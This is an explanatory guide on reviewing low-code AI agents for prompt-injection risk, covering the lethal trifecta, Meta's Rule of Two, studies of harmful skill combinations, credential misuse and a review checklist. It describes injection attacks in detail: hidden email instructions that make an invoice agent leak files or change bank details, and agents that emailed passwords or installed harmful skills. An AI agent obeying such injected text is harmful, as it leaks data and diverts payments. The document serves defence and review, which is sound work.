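Many workflows start only after an employee has read and approved the input. This protects the agent only if the employee sees the same text that the model receives.

The employee and the agent often do not see the same text. For instance, a browser hides the comments that web developers leave in a page's code, but an agent that receives the code can read them. Fendley and colleagues also consider collapsed sections and characters that do not print. Even text in full view may be in a language or an encoding that the model can read and the employee cannot. Chang and colleagues therefore judge whether text is visible on a particular screen and whether a particular reader can understand it. A reviewer can do the same by opening the approval screen and comparing it with what the agent receives.

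People can also miss an attack written in visible, readable text. In another of their cases, an attacker filed a report about a software problem in a public project on GitHub. It looked like a normal report, so the user asked an agent to deal with it, and the agent published information from private projects. To spot the attack, a reader would have had to work out what the agent could do with the report.

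Reading each item separately may miss an attack that is split across several. Two web pages each supplied part of an attack on Devin, an AI agent for programmers, and together caused it to expose its files to the internet. Someone checking only one of the pages would have had less to notice.

The content may also change after the employee approves it. Fendley and colleagues describe attackers who supply something harmless, wait for it to pass the check, and edit it before the agent retrieves it. Programmers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem. It could arise in a low-code workflow when an approval step displays a shared document but passes on only a link, so the agent opens whatever the document contains by then. The reviewer needs to find out whether the agent receives the approved copy or fetches the document again. The reviewer should count the content as seen only if the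 agent receives the approved copy and the employee could see all of it.

### The invoice agent's inputs

Microsoft describes the invoice agent without saying whether it opens attachments or what the customer-records tool returns after an update. The list below includes attachments, in case the agent opens them, and the updated record, on the assumption that the tool returns it, as many such tools do. The builder would have to check both. The builder would probably overlook the returned record because the tool is meant for writing to the database, but the record may contain text that someone else put there earlier. The agent in this set-up has no memory, web search, calendar or connection to other agents. If someone adds one, the list needs a new row for it.

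| Input | Who can write to it | Does it reach the model? | Does a person see it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's name and address, subject and body of the email | Anyone who can send email | Yes | No |
| Attachments | Anyone who can send email | Only if the agent opens them | No |
| Finance-policy file | The builder and anyone else who can replace the file | Yes, the passages that a search finds | Yes, if someone checks each new version before uploading it |
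| Customer record returned by the records tool | Employees, earlier senders whose details the agent stored, and visitors to any web form that feeds the database | Yes, the fields that the tool returns | Not reliably |
| Result of the email tool | The email service | Yes, usually a short status message | No |
| Tool names and descriptions | The builder and the connector's supplier | Yes | At set-up, but perhaps not after later changes |

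## Tracing how safe components combine into an unsafe path

The list of inputs shows where an attacker's text can enter the agent. The damage this text can do depends on what else the agent can read and do in the same run, so the reviewer next traces execution paths. An execution path is one possible sequence of trigger, reads and actions, such as receiving an email, searching a file and sending a reply.

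Suppose a company has three agents. One reads mail from strangers and sorts it into folders. Another looks up customer records for the sales staff, who are its only users. A third emails a price list to subscribers every week. A reviewer could reasonably approve all three. A hostile email might end up in the wrong folder, but the agent that reads it can't access customer records or send email. But if a builder gives all three agents' abilities to a single agent, a stranger's email may cause it to look up customer records and send them to the stranger. None of the separate agents had this path, so a reviewer who approves connectors one at a time can approve every part of an unsafe agent.

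### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes three features of an agent that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to them. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely.

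The last part is an outbound channel, which is any action that can get data to an outsider. Email is one example, and Willison also counts web requests, images loaded from an outside address and links offered for the user to click. A public chatbot can leak data without any of these, because its reply goes to whoever asked. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an attacker questions a chatbot on a company's website and extracts customer information from its knowledge source.

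A single connector can supply the whole trifecta. Willison cites one for GitHub that could read reports filed by strangers, access private projects and publish changes. A mailbox connector can do the same if it reads incoming mail, searches old mail and sends replies. The reviewer therefore has to list what each connector can do, since the number of connectors is a poor measure of the risk.

Willison names 17 products where he had seen this kind of attack, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Builders who combine the parts themselves can't count on a vendor to do this for them. Although Microsoft could fix the flaw that Zenity found in Copilot Studio, it can't decide whether Contoso's invoice agent should be able to send email.

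Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. It allows an agent to have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a customer record. A new session starts with an empty context, so the model's input no longer includes the earlier text.

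Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has all three properties. An attacker's message could make the assistant collect and forward private mail. The designer could remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or [B] by giving it no real data. To restrict [C], the designer could let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

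The two proposals overlap a good deal, but they would lead a reviewer to different decisions in some cases:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | Data theft and unwanted actions |
| What the agent can do at the end of the path | Send data out | Send data out or change something |
| What the reviewer examines | The combination of tools | One session |
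| If the agent needs all three parts | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that send no data out. Suppose an email causes the invoice agent to replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Contoso's next payment meant for the supplier then goes to the attacker, although no private data has left the company.

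The Rule of Two may catch this attack, depending on how the reviewer interprets [B]. The agent reads a stranger's email and changes a record, so it has [A] and [C]. If the reviewer counts the customer-management system as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A reviewer who looks only for confidential data might count two properties and approve the agent. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) raised a related objection to Meta's diagram, which marked untrustworthy input combined with the ability to change state as safe. He pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without access to private data.

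Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and does not claim that an agent with only two properties is secure. It says that ordinary precautions such as limiting permissions are still necessary, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

Another problem with counting properties by session is that an attacker's text can stay in a customer record until a different agent reads it in a later session. If that agent's builder regards the database as trusted, the agent appears to have only [B] and [C], even though the attack spans both sessions. The rule works here only if the reviewer has marked the record as an untrusted input.

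### Microsoft's attack on the invoice agent

Microsoft's attack uses the same abilities that let the invoice agent help the supplier with invoice 2071. An outside attacker sends an email that appears to be invoice data but contains hidden instructions for the agent to search its knowledge for unrelated sensitive information and send it to the attacker's mailbox.

The email starts the agent. The orchestrator may interpret the hidden instructions as a valid request and add a knowledge search to its plan. The search returns text from the finance-policy file, which becomes part of the model's input for the next step. The orchestrator then uses the email tool to send that text to the attacker.

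| Stage | Invoice 2071 | Microsoft's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | An invoice and a question about payment dates | Apparent invoice data and hidden instructions |
| Added knowledge search | Looks for payment dates | Looks for sensitive information |
| Outgoing email | Answers the supplier's question | Sends the search result to the attacker |

Microsoft acknowledges that, under certain conditions, an email's content can lead the orchestrator to bypass the limits in the builder's instructions. Restricting the email tool to replies might not help either, because the attacker can write from the mailbox where they want to receive the information. The agent then only has to reply to the sender, as the builder asked.

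In Microsoft's account, a runtime check blocks the search before it runs. The post describes a scenario based on known attack techniques rather than a reported incident, and it gives no estimate of how often the attack would succeed without the check. It also promotes the product that supplies the check.

How serious the theft would be depends on what the file contains. Microsoft refers to sensitive information in the agent's knowledge, but the only source in the set-up is the finance-policy file. If Contoso gives the same information to every supplier, the attacker gains nothing. But the file might state the amount below which Contoso pays an invoice without a second signature, which would help a fraudster. The path could therefore become harmful when someone uploads a new version of the file, even if nobody changes the agent's tools.

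### Counting the candidate paths

Tracing one attack does not reveal the others, but a simple count gives the reviewer a list of combinations to examine. The formula and figures here are an illustration based on Microsoft's set-up and do not come from Microsoft.

Let *s* be the number of untrusted inputs, *r* the number of stores the agent can read, and *o* the number of actions that send data out or write to a record. A candidate path combines one input, one store and one action, so there are up to *s* × *r* × *o* candidates.

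Assume the invoice agent can look up customer records as well as update them. It has one untrusted input, the email with its attachments. It can read two stores, the policy file and the customer records, and take two actions, sending an email and updating a record. This makes 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 candidate paths.

Suppose the builder also connects the agent to shared documents so that it can compare invoices with contracts. This adds another store. It also adds another untrusted input, because colleagues or outside partners can edit some of the documents. The count rises to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, although the connector may seem harmless because it is read-only.

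The reviewer can then ask what each combination would achieve:

| What the agent reads | If it then sends an email | If it then updates a customer record |
|---|---|---|
| Finance-policy file | Harmless if Contoso gives the same information to every supplier | Harmless apart from irrelevant text in the record |
| Customer records | Harmful, because an outsider can receive other customers' details | Harmful, because the agent can find a particular supplier and change its bank details |
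| Shared documents | Harmful if the agent can open confidential ones | Depends on who can read the record |

Before the builder adds the documents, only the top two rows apply. Two of their four candidates are harmful, and the other two are harmless as long as the policy file contains nothing confidential. After the builder adds the documents, each cell represents two candidates, because the attacker's text can arrive in an email or a document. Of these twelve, four are harmless, and six are harmful if the agent can open confidential documents. The other two could copy text from a confidential contract into a customer record, which matters if more people can read the record than the contract.

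One of the six is Microsoft's other scenario, in which an employee edits a document to obtain a file they cannot open. The employee's text enters through a shared document, the agent reads another document, and the result leaves by email. Adding one read-only connector therefore made this attack possible and raised the number of harmful candidates from two to six.

The totals depend on the input list, which for the invoice agent also included customer records. If those records count as untrusted, the totals become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 before the new connector and 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 after it. Leaving out one input can hide a large share of the paths.

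The formula also leaves out paths that don't need a store. For example, an attacker can put a false bank account number in the email, and the agent can write it to the record without looking anything up. There are *s* × *o* such paths, which adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the original four and 2 × 2 = 4 to the later twelve.

These figures count candidate paths and don't measure how likely each one is. The orchestrator might never take some of them, while another might work on the first attempt. The count ignores most differences in wording and step order, so it is much smaller than the number of possible plans. It helps the reviewer only if someone then examines each candidate.

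### What happens when agents combine skills

In 2026, several research groups studied combinations of skills that each pass inspection on their own. Their experiments used coding agents and general assistants, whose skills can contain scripts as well as instructions.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common risky pairs are. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used text-matching rules to identify eight capabilities. They also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, which together could allow data theft.

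Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination. They form 211,575 pairs, of which the rules flagged 47,075, or 22.25 per cent. Many of these were false alarms, partly because the rules matched words in a skill's description as well as its code. The researchers therefore had two models and then a person assess a sample of 200 matches between a pair and a forbidden combination. After adjusting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2 per cent of the matches were real risks (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 27.4 per cent).

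One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the 18.2 per cent does not directly give the share of risky pairs. With an additional assumption about these overlaps, the researchers projected that about 4 per cent of all pairs, or roughly 8,600, were risky. This is far below the 22 per cent that the rules flagged, but inspecting skills one at a time would miss all of these risky pairs.

An agent that has a risky pair may not use it. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the program in 36 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a later run, Claude Opus 4.7 usually issued the download command but never the command to run the program.

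The researchers then kept the request the same and changed only which skills six other models received. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials without any skills and in 11 of 18 with the risky pair, so the pair did not make them more willing. However, this test measured only their replies and gave them no tools. In another small test, hidden instructions produced no harmful tool calls in 27 attempts. These results suggest that a forbidden combination shows what an agent could do, but whether it does so depends largely on the model and the request.

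In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what agents did when they had both parts of a harmful path. Each of the 150 cases paired a skill that could find something, such as a device or an access setting, with another that could change it. They ran each case five times on nine models and checked the result in a simulated environment. They counted a success only if the agent had changed the item it found, not if it had only described the change.

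The attacks never succeeded with only the finding skill and succeeded in 1.4 per cent of trials with only the changing skill. With both skills and an ordinary task description, the average success rate rose to 33.6 per cent. Part of this difference arises because an agent without the finding skill had little chance of meeting the definition of success. The 33.6 per cent rate is more informative than the difference, because it shows that models often connected the two skills without being told to form a harmful sequence.

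In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 4,000 public skills for dangerous pairs and selected 70 for each of eight harmful behaviours, or 560 in total. In one pair, the first skill loaded passwords and keys from a settings file, and the second sent data to an outside address. The researchers ran the pairs in an isolated environment and counted an attack only when the intended effect occurred.

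Unmodified pairs of skills caused the intended harm in 27.9 per cent of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the prompt helped the model connect them. In a comparison that used only a benign task description, the selected pairs did so in 17.0 per cent of trials and randomly chosen pairs in 3.1 per cent. The selected pairs indicate what an attacker could find by searching a public collection. The random pairs are probably a better guide to accidental combinations, although builders rarely choose components at random.

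*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to office work. It has 380 tasks in six professional fields, including finance, law and medicine. Each task has a clean version and two versions with injected instructions, for a total of 1,140 test records. The attacks typically used one skill to read sensitive information, another to process it and a third to send it out or act on it. In one case, an agent doing a compliance check read an attacker's text on a web page. It then collected database passwords, put them in an audit report and emailed the report to an outside address.

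On OpenClaw, one of the two agent systems tested, the overall attack success rate ranged from 12.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 45.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 when the injected text named no skills. For data theft alone, the range was 19.7 to 71.1 per cent. A language model judged success by reading the record of each run, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. This is weaker evidence than checking the environment directly, but the record included the agent's tool calls as well as its final answer.

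Liu and colleagues also found that a middle step could help the attacker. In a test with DeepSeek-V4, the attack's average success rate was 35.2 per cent for two-skill paths and 55.4 per cent for three-skill paths, but only 21.8 per cent for six-skill paths. They suggest that formatting the data as a report makes sending it look like routine work, but that each further step gives the attack another chance to fail. When tracing a path, a reviewer should therefore include components that summarise or reformat data, even if they can't read a data store or send anything.

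The main lesson also applies to low-code agents, because an orchestrator can pass one component's result to another. A connector that reads customer records and one that sends email can form the same kind of unsafe path as two skills. The lesson applies less to a fixed workflow, where the builder decides which results go to which step. Wang and colleagues assume that all skills are available in one session without isolation, a setup closer to an orchestrator than to a fixed workflow.

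These percentages do not apply to low-code agents. Many skills can run commands or open any file on a computer, whereas a connector often has a narrow set of operations. Public skills also come from many developers, while a company may allow only a few connectors. But a low-code connector may have direct access to a company's customer database, and an incoming email can start the agent without a user present. None of the four studies tested Copilot Studio or n8n, so they do not show how often an attack on the invoice agent would succeed.

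### Whether better models will refuse

Choosing a more resistant model can clearly reduce the risk, as results vary widely between models. In the test by Xie and colleagues that combined finding and changing skills, DeepSeek-V4 caused the harmful change in 91.5 per cent of trials with an ordinary task description, GPT-5.4 did so in 4.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

But newer models are not always more resistant. GPT-5.5 caused the harmful change in 48.1 per cent of trials, about eleven times the rate of GPT-5.4. A model that resists one kind of path may also follow another. Xie and colleagues ran a separate test in which a harmless-looking review skill endorsed a harmful skill before the agent decided whether to install it. Without the endorsement, the five models almost always declined. The table compares their results in the two tests:

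| Model | Combined two skills to make a harmful change | Installed a harmful skill after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in one test but installed the harmful skill every time in the other. A low-code agent could have a similar weakness if one component marks an invoice as checked and the orchestrator treats that mark as permission to pay it.

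These tests concern combinations of skills. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect prompt injection more generally, using 19 models and 40 long computer tasks. Instructions for 56 kinds of attack were placed in content such as files and program output. A language model judged whether each attack had influenced the agent's actions, and the average success rate was 19.6 per cent.

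In the judge's assessment, GPT-5.4 had a lower rate than GPT-5, 12.6 per cent against 26.3 per cent, which supports the case for better models. A separate automatic check for traces of the attack found a smaller improvement, from 25.8 to 19.6 per cent. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano had a lower rate than both on each measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the judge's assessment, 3.2 per cent, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the researchers warn against treating this as evidence that it resists the attack.

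No model refused outright in more than 1.0 per cent of runs. GPT-5 often carried out the injected instructions as if they were part of the user's task, and it completed that task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs.

The benchmark gave its agents broad control of a computer through typed commands. The invoice agent has far fewer tools, so the 19.6 per cent is a poor estimate of its risk. The surrounding software also affects the results. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, only 102 (22.4 per cent) worked again. The benchmark includes no model newer than GPT-5.4, and later models may be more resistant. Still, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, including leading models with defences.

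Even a low attack success rate may be too high for an agent that anyone can email. Willison calls a detection rate of 95 per cent a failing grade in web security. If each hostile email had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because if one email fails, similar ones may fail too. But an attacker can also learn from failures and change the wording.

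Risk also grows with the number of paths. Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path as the probability that the agent takes it, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to harm. If *N* paths each have risk *r*, the chance that at least one causes harm is approximately 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. They call this formula a rough way to account for risk, since real failures may be related.

Suppose each harmful path carries a 1 per cent risk. The invoice agent's original two harmful candidates then give a total risk of about 2 per cent. After the builder adds shared documents, the six harmful candidates give about 6 per cent. A model that halved the risk of each path would reduce this to about 3 per cent, which is still higher than the original 2 per cent.

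Meta intends its rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If that happens, builders may be able to allow paths that are too dangerous now. For now, a reviewer who approves a harmful path because the model refused it in a test would have to test it again whenever the platform changes the model.

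## Checking whose permissions the agent uses and who can reach it

A harmful path works only if the account used for each step has permission to carry it out. The invoice agent can replace a supplier's bank details only if its account in the customer-management system is allowed to edit them. The reviewer therefore needs to know which account each tool uses and who can direct the agent when it uses that tool.

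### Three accounts an agent can use

An agent may act as the person using it. If a salesperson asks for a customer record, the agent requests it under the salesperson's account, and the database refuses if that account has no access. An agent may instead use its builder's credentials, which give it the builder's permissions whoever is asking. Or it may have its own account, with permissions that an administrator assigns.

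Suppose Contoso has 3,000 customer records. A salesperson can open 40 of them, while the builder, who works in finance, can open and edit them all. The builder makes an agent whose only tool reads and edits customer records, then shares the agent with the sales department.

| Account the tool uses | What the salesperson can reach through the agent |
|---|---|
| The salesperson's | The same 40 records as before |
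| The builder's | All 3,000 records, with the right to edit them |
| The agent's own | Whatever the administrator allowed, such as reading the invoice status of all 3,000 customers |

The agent can still do only what its tool allows. The salesperson can't use it to read the builder's mail, because it has no tool for reading mail.

Microsoft advises builders to use their own credentials only for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number from a postcode, or where everyone has access to the service anyway. If only some users may see the data, each user should sign in. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the builder to recognise which lookups are low-risk.

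It is easy to overlook that an agent can have its own identity without its tools using that identity to reach data. Copilot Studio can give each new agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, and Microsoft records the agent's creator as its "sponsor". To let the agent read Dataverse, Microsoft's database service for business applications, someone must also create a user account for the agent and assign security roles to it, according to Microsoft's preview documentation.

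The Entra entry helps a reviewer because it lists the connectors that the agent may call. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that adding a whole connector gives the agent every operation in it, while adding single actions gives it only those. But the list omits custom connectors and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. Administrators can attach conditions to the agent's identity, such as a required network location, but in the June 2026 documentation these applied only when the agent ran in Teams.

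### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person directing it and uses them on that person's behalf. The salesperson's agent becomes one if it has the builder's credentials. When the salesperson asks for a record outside their 40, the agent requests it under the builder's account. The database confirms that the builder may open the record and returns it. The permission check works as designed, but nothing checks whether the salesperson may see the record.

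The travel agent that Tenable built had the same weakness. Customers had no access to the reservation list, but the agent could edit it, and customers could tell the agent what to write.

Making the agent act as its user solves this problem when the user is the one overreaching. It helps less when someone else's text directs the agent. In Microsoft's scenario, an insider edits a SharePoint document to obtain a confidential file, and the tool that opens the files already uses the signed-in user's identity. Microsoft doesn't say who was using the agent, but because the tool uses that person's identity, it was presumably a colleague with access to the file.

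The agent uses its user's credentials, which limits the damage because it can open only what that user can open. But it still has more access than the insider whose instructions it follows. If those instructions are in a document, the agent can expose less when a trainee asks for a summary than when the finance director does. An insider who knows this can choose a document that the finance director is likely to read.

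### Which credentials are the default

A February 2026 Microsoft post on common mistakes in agent set-ups is unclear about whether the platform's defaults are safe enough for a reviewer to skip this check. It says builders may end up with their own credentials because certain tools use these by default, but then says tools use the end user's credentials by default. It also describes sign-in as the recommended default, yet lists leaving sign-in "in its default state" as one reason why agents lack it.

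Microsoft's documentation from April and May 2026 mostly resolves the contradiction, because the default depends on the part:

| Part or setting | Default | Can the builder change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors and flows | The user's credentials | Yes, with a warning |
| Computer use (preview) | The builder's credentials | Yes |
| Event triggers | The builder's credentials | No |
| Sign-in | Users must sign in with Microsoft | Yes, with a warning |
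| Sharing | Nobody | Yes, with a warning if the builder shares the agent with the whole organisation |

The rows on connectors, sign-in and sharing come from Microsoft's page about the security scan that Copilot Studio runs before publication. Computer use is a tool that operates a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Microsoft warns that if a builder shares an agent that has this tool on its default setting, anyone who uses the agent can act on that computer with the builder's access.

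Event triggers matter most for the invoice agent. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* says they can use only the builder's credentials, and that an agent running without a user needs those credentials for every action that requires signing in. This may be changing. According to a Microsoft notice reprinted by itelio, a preview of triggers that run with a user's credentials was due on 30 July 2026, and existing triggers would keep working as before.

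Security specialists also get the defaults wrong, or at least simplify them. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security firm BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials for a tool's connection by default. Microsoft's documentation contradicts this for connectors and flows. His broader point, that a low-privileged employee can reach a high-privileged agent through Teams, holds wherever the agent uses its creator's credentials, whether by default or by choice.

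Builders have understandable reasons to let an agent use their own credentials. Duffy (2026) wrote on a Microsoft help forum that he wanted colleagues to use an agent to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests. He reasoned that his own read-only access was sufficient, and the agent worked once he switched the tool to his credentials. The blog It Ain't Boring (2025) describes a similar case where an agent kept asking the builder to verify a connection that already appeared to work, because a setting required the user's credentials. These are only two anecdotes, but in both, the safer setting looked like a fault that the builder's credentials would fix.

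Duffy's access is read-only, so colleagues can't change anything through the agent, but they could still read tickets that he can open and they can't, if the tool can fetch them.

Where builders publish an agent can also lead them to use their own credentials. Microsoft lists the demonstration website and mobile apps among the channels where users can't sign in to an agent's tools. A builder who publishes there has to supply an account for any tool that requires one.

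Administrators can forbid the use of the builder's credentials, but only for a whole environment, the administrative unit that holds a group of agents. Every tool in that environment then switches to the user's credentials. Microsoft warns that agents running in the background then fail because no user is present to sign in, so the invoice agent would stop working. The setting is off by default, and a notice that itelio reprinted gave 25 August 2026 as the date for its general release.

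### Microsoft's help-desk agent

The same February post opens with an invented help-desk agent that shows how several reasonable choices combine. Someone on the support team writes simple instructions and connects the agent to a company database through an MCP tool. The agent can look up customer information in internal tables, so its answers are better than those of an agent limited to general procedures.

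The builder then decides that the agent doesn't need sign-in. The agent is only for internal use, and the builder thinks the data belong to the employees anyway. Colleagues would all pass the sign-in check, so the builder expects it would only slow them down.

Without sign-in, the agent can't distinguish employees from outsiders, so anyone who has the link can use it. "Shared internally" then means only that the link was sent to employees, and one of them might forward it or paste it into a reply to a customer.

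Without sign-in, the agent can't identify the user, so the database tool can't use that person's permissions. Microsoft doesn't say which account the tool uses instead, but it has to be the builder's or another stored account. A stranger with the link can request any data that account can fetch through the tool. The builder's second reason was weak from the start, because the tables hold customer records and few companies would let every employee read all of them.

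The exposure comes from the combination of the database connection, the stored account and the open link. Restoring sign-in alone would keep strangers out, but every employee could still see whatever data the stored account can access. Switching the tool to the user's credentials would fix both problems, because it also requires sign-in. If the builder disconnected the database but left the link open, a stranger would get only general help-desk advice.

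Microsoft finds more than half of its ten common misconfigurations in this one agent, but doesn't say which ones. It also says, without giving a count, that such agents are surprisingly common in real organisations.

A reviewer should check the sign-in setting directly, because the logs may not show changes to it. When Datadog Security Labs changed an agent's sign-in settings in a test, the log entry described in Microsoft's documentation did not appear. Microsoft may have fixed this since. A quick test is to open the agent's link in a private browser window, where no company account is signed in.

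Administrators can also use a control, currently in preview, to block agents that don't require sign-in across an environment. Its option names are easy to misunderstand. Microsoft says "No authentication" lets builders choose any method, including none, while "Allow all supported authentication methods" rules out anonymous access. If a published agent breaks a newly chosen rule, it stops responding until someone corrects its settings.

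### A chatbot that is meant to be public

Some agents have to work without sign-in, such as the website chatbot in Microsoft's scenario. Its knowledge source includes customer information and internal contacts. An attacker first asks the chatbot questions designed to reveal its tools and knowledge sources, then extracts the customer information and contacts.

Zenity's researchers began their attack on the customer-service replica in the same way. Microsoft says Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. That may stop an attacker who asks clumsily, but it might not stop a visitor's ordinary question that happens to match a customer's record.

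The main fault is that the company has given a public chatbot information that the public should not have, and relies on the model alone to withhold it from visitors. Hiding the list of tools would not fix this. A public agent should contain only knowledge sources that the company would post on its website, so the reviewer can read each source and check whether it meets that standard.

### People who reach the agent without opening it

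Sharing settings determine who can chat with an agent, but anyone who knows the invoice address can direct the invoice agent, even if the builder has shared it with nobody. Because the agent runs without a user, it acts with the builder's credentials. A stranger can therefore direct a program that has a finance employee's access to customer records, which is a clear example of the confused deputy problem.

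If the builder also shares the agent with colleagues so they can ask it about payment terms, those colleagues may gain the same access through the chat. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning about this that builders see before publishing. A builder thinking only of suppliers could easily dismiss the warning, because it refers to "users" and the agent doesn't seem to have any.

The builder's permissions may also change after the review. If the builder moves to a job with wider access, the agent will probably gain that access too, although nobody has edited it. If the builder leaves, the agent may keep running with nobody responsible for it, which Microsoft lists as a common problem. Incidents are also harder to investigate, because the connected service will usually record the agent's actions under the builder's name. When an agent has its own identity, the log can show that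 an agent carried out the action.

### Agents that call other agents

Connecting one agent to another can extend the reach of both. Suppose Contoso has a payroll agent that six people in the personnel department use. Its database tool uses the builder's credentials, which is tolerable because all six are allowed to see every salary. Another builder makes an onboarding agent for all 900 employees and connects it to the payroll agent so that new staff can ask when they will be paid. If the payroll agent accepts these calls, all 900 employees can query it through the onboarding agent, although its sharing list still has six names.

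A reviewer who looked only at the onboarding agent's own tools would find no access to salaries. To find its full reach, the reviewer has to add what each connected agent can reach:

R(A) = P(A) ∪ R(B₁) ∪ R(B₂) ∪ …

Here P(A) is everything that agent A's own tools and knowledge sources can reach, and B₁, B₂ and so on are the agents that A can call. Each of these may call others, so the reviewer has to follow every chain to its end. The result is an upper limit on what A can reach, because a called agent may refuse some requests or return only part of what it can read.

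The payroll agent's permissions, by contrast, are unchanged, but its audience now includes everyone who can reach the onboarding agent. That includes outsiders if they can email the onboarding agent. A new connection should therefore prompt a new review of both agents, and the payroll agent's builder has to know that the connection exists.

Passing the employee's identity along with the request helps only if the last tool in the chain uses it. For example, the database can block access to a colleague's salary if the payroll tool signs in as the employee, but not if it signs in as the builder, because the database then doesn't receive the employee's identity.

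Connected agents can also change after approval. When the payroll agent's builder adds a tool for changing bank accounts, the onboarding agent's users may be able to use that tool the same day. The review should also cover forgotten agents because, as Microsoft points out, a published agent can still receive calls after people stop using it.

### The review questions

The order of the questions matters because the later ones depend on the answers to the first two. "Audience" below means everyone who can chat with the agent, set off its trigger or reach it through another agent.

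| Question | Answer that should stop publication |
|---|---|
| 1. Who is in the agent's audience? | People whom the builder didn't intend, such as anyone with the link to an internal agent |
| 2. Which account does each trigger, tool and knowledge source use? | Nobody can say for one or more of them |
| 3. Where it is the builder's account or the agent's own, may the whole audience see and do everything that the account allows through that part? | No |
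| 4. Where it is the user's account, can someone else's text make the agent read that user's private data and send it out? | Yes, and nothing reliable checks the sending step |
| 5. May the whole audience read every knowledge source in full? | No, and only written instructions protect the rest |
| 6. What can the agents that this one calls reach, and has someone reviewed them for this audience? | Nobody has, or they can reach something that the audience may not have |
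| 7. Who is responsible for the agent, and who takes over if that person leaves? | Nobody |

The invoice agent passes the first two questions. Its audience is anyone who can send an email, as the builder intended, and its trigger and both tools use the builder's account. It fails the third if that account can edit every supplier's bank details through the records tool, because Contoso would not let everyone who can email the agent do that. If the account could only add new invoices, Contoso might reasonably accept the risk of a few false entries and go on to the remaining questions.

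## Checking agents automatically before and after publication

A reviewer can answer these questions by hand for one agent, but a company may have hundreds, and a builder can change an agent after it is approved. A program can read every agent's configuration and repeat the check each night. For the invoice agent, the program can list the owner, the trigger, the tools, the account each tool uses and the people who can chat with the agent.

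The program can't read the plan because the orchestrator writes one only when an email arrives. It also can't determine how sensitive the policy file is, so checking the settings gives the same result whether or not the file contains anything worth stealing.

### Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

The February 2026 post in which Microsoft described the help-desk agent lists ten common misconfigurations of Copilot Studio agents. Two automatic checks apply to them. Copilot Studio runs a security scan that warns the builder during design and again at publication. Security teams can also run queries in Microsoft's Defender portal, which search the settings of all the organisation's agents at once. The post provides at least one query for each misconfiguration, 17 in all, but lists a scan warning for only three:

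| What it exposes | Misconfiguration | Does the scan warn the builder? | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, to too many people | Sharing with the whole organisation or broad groups | Yes | Does everyone in the group need it? |
| | No sign-in | Yes | Is the agent meant for the public? |
| Permissions and secrets | Builder's credentials | Yes | May every user do what the builder can do through the tool? |
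| | Passwords or keys written into the agent | No | Who could have copied them? |
| Other systems, or a way out for data | Risky web requests | No | Would a connector do the same job? |
| | Email to outsiders, or to recipients the model chooses | No | Does the job require it? |
| | MCP tools | No | What can each one do, and is it still needed? |
| The plan, to misdirection | An orchestrator without instructions | No | What is the agent for? |
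| Forgotten access | Unused agents, connections and actions | No | Has someone abandoned it, or is it only needed occasionally? |
| | No active owner | No | Who takes over? |

The best time to warn a builder is before anyone can use the agent. But the builder chose the setting, probably for a reason, and may ignore the warning. The builder of the help-desk agent thought sign-in was unnecessary and might well have dismissed it. Microsoft argues that warnings ensure such choices are deliberate, but a builder can deliberately choose a setting without understanding what it exposes.

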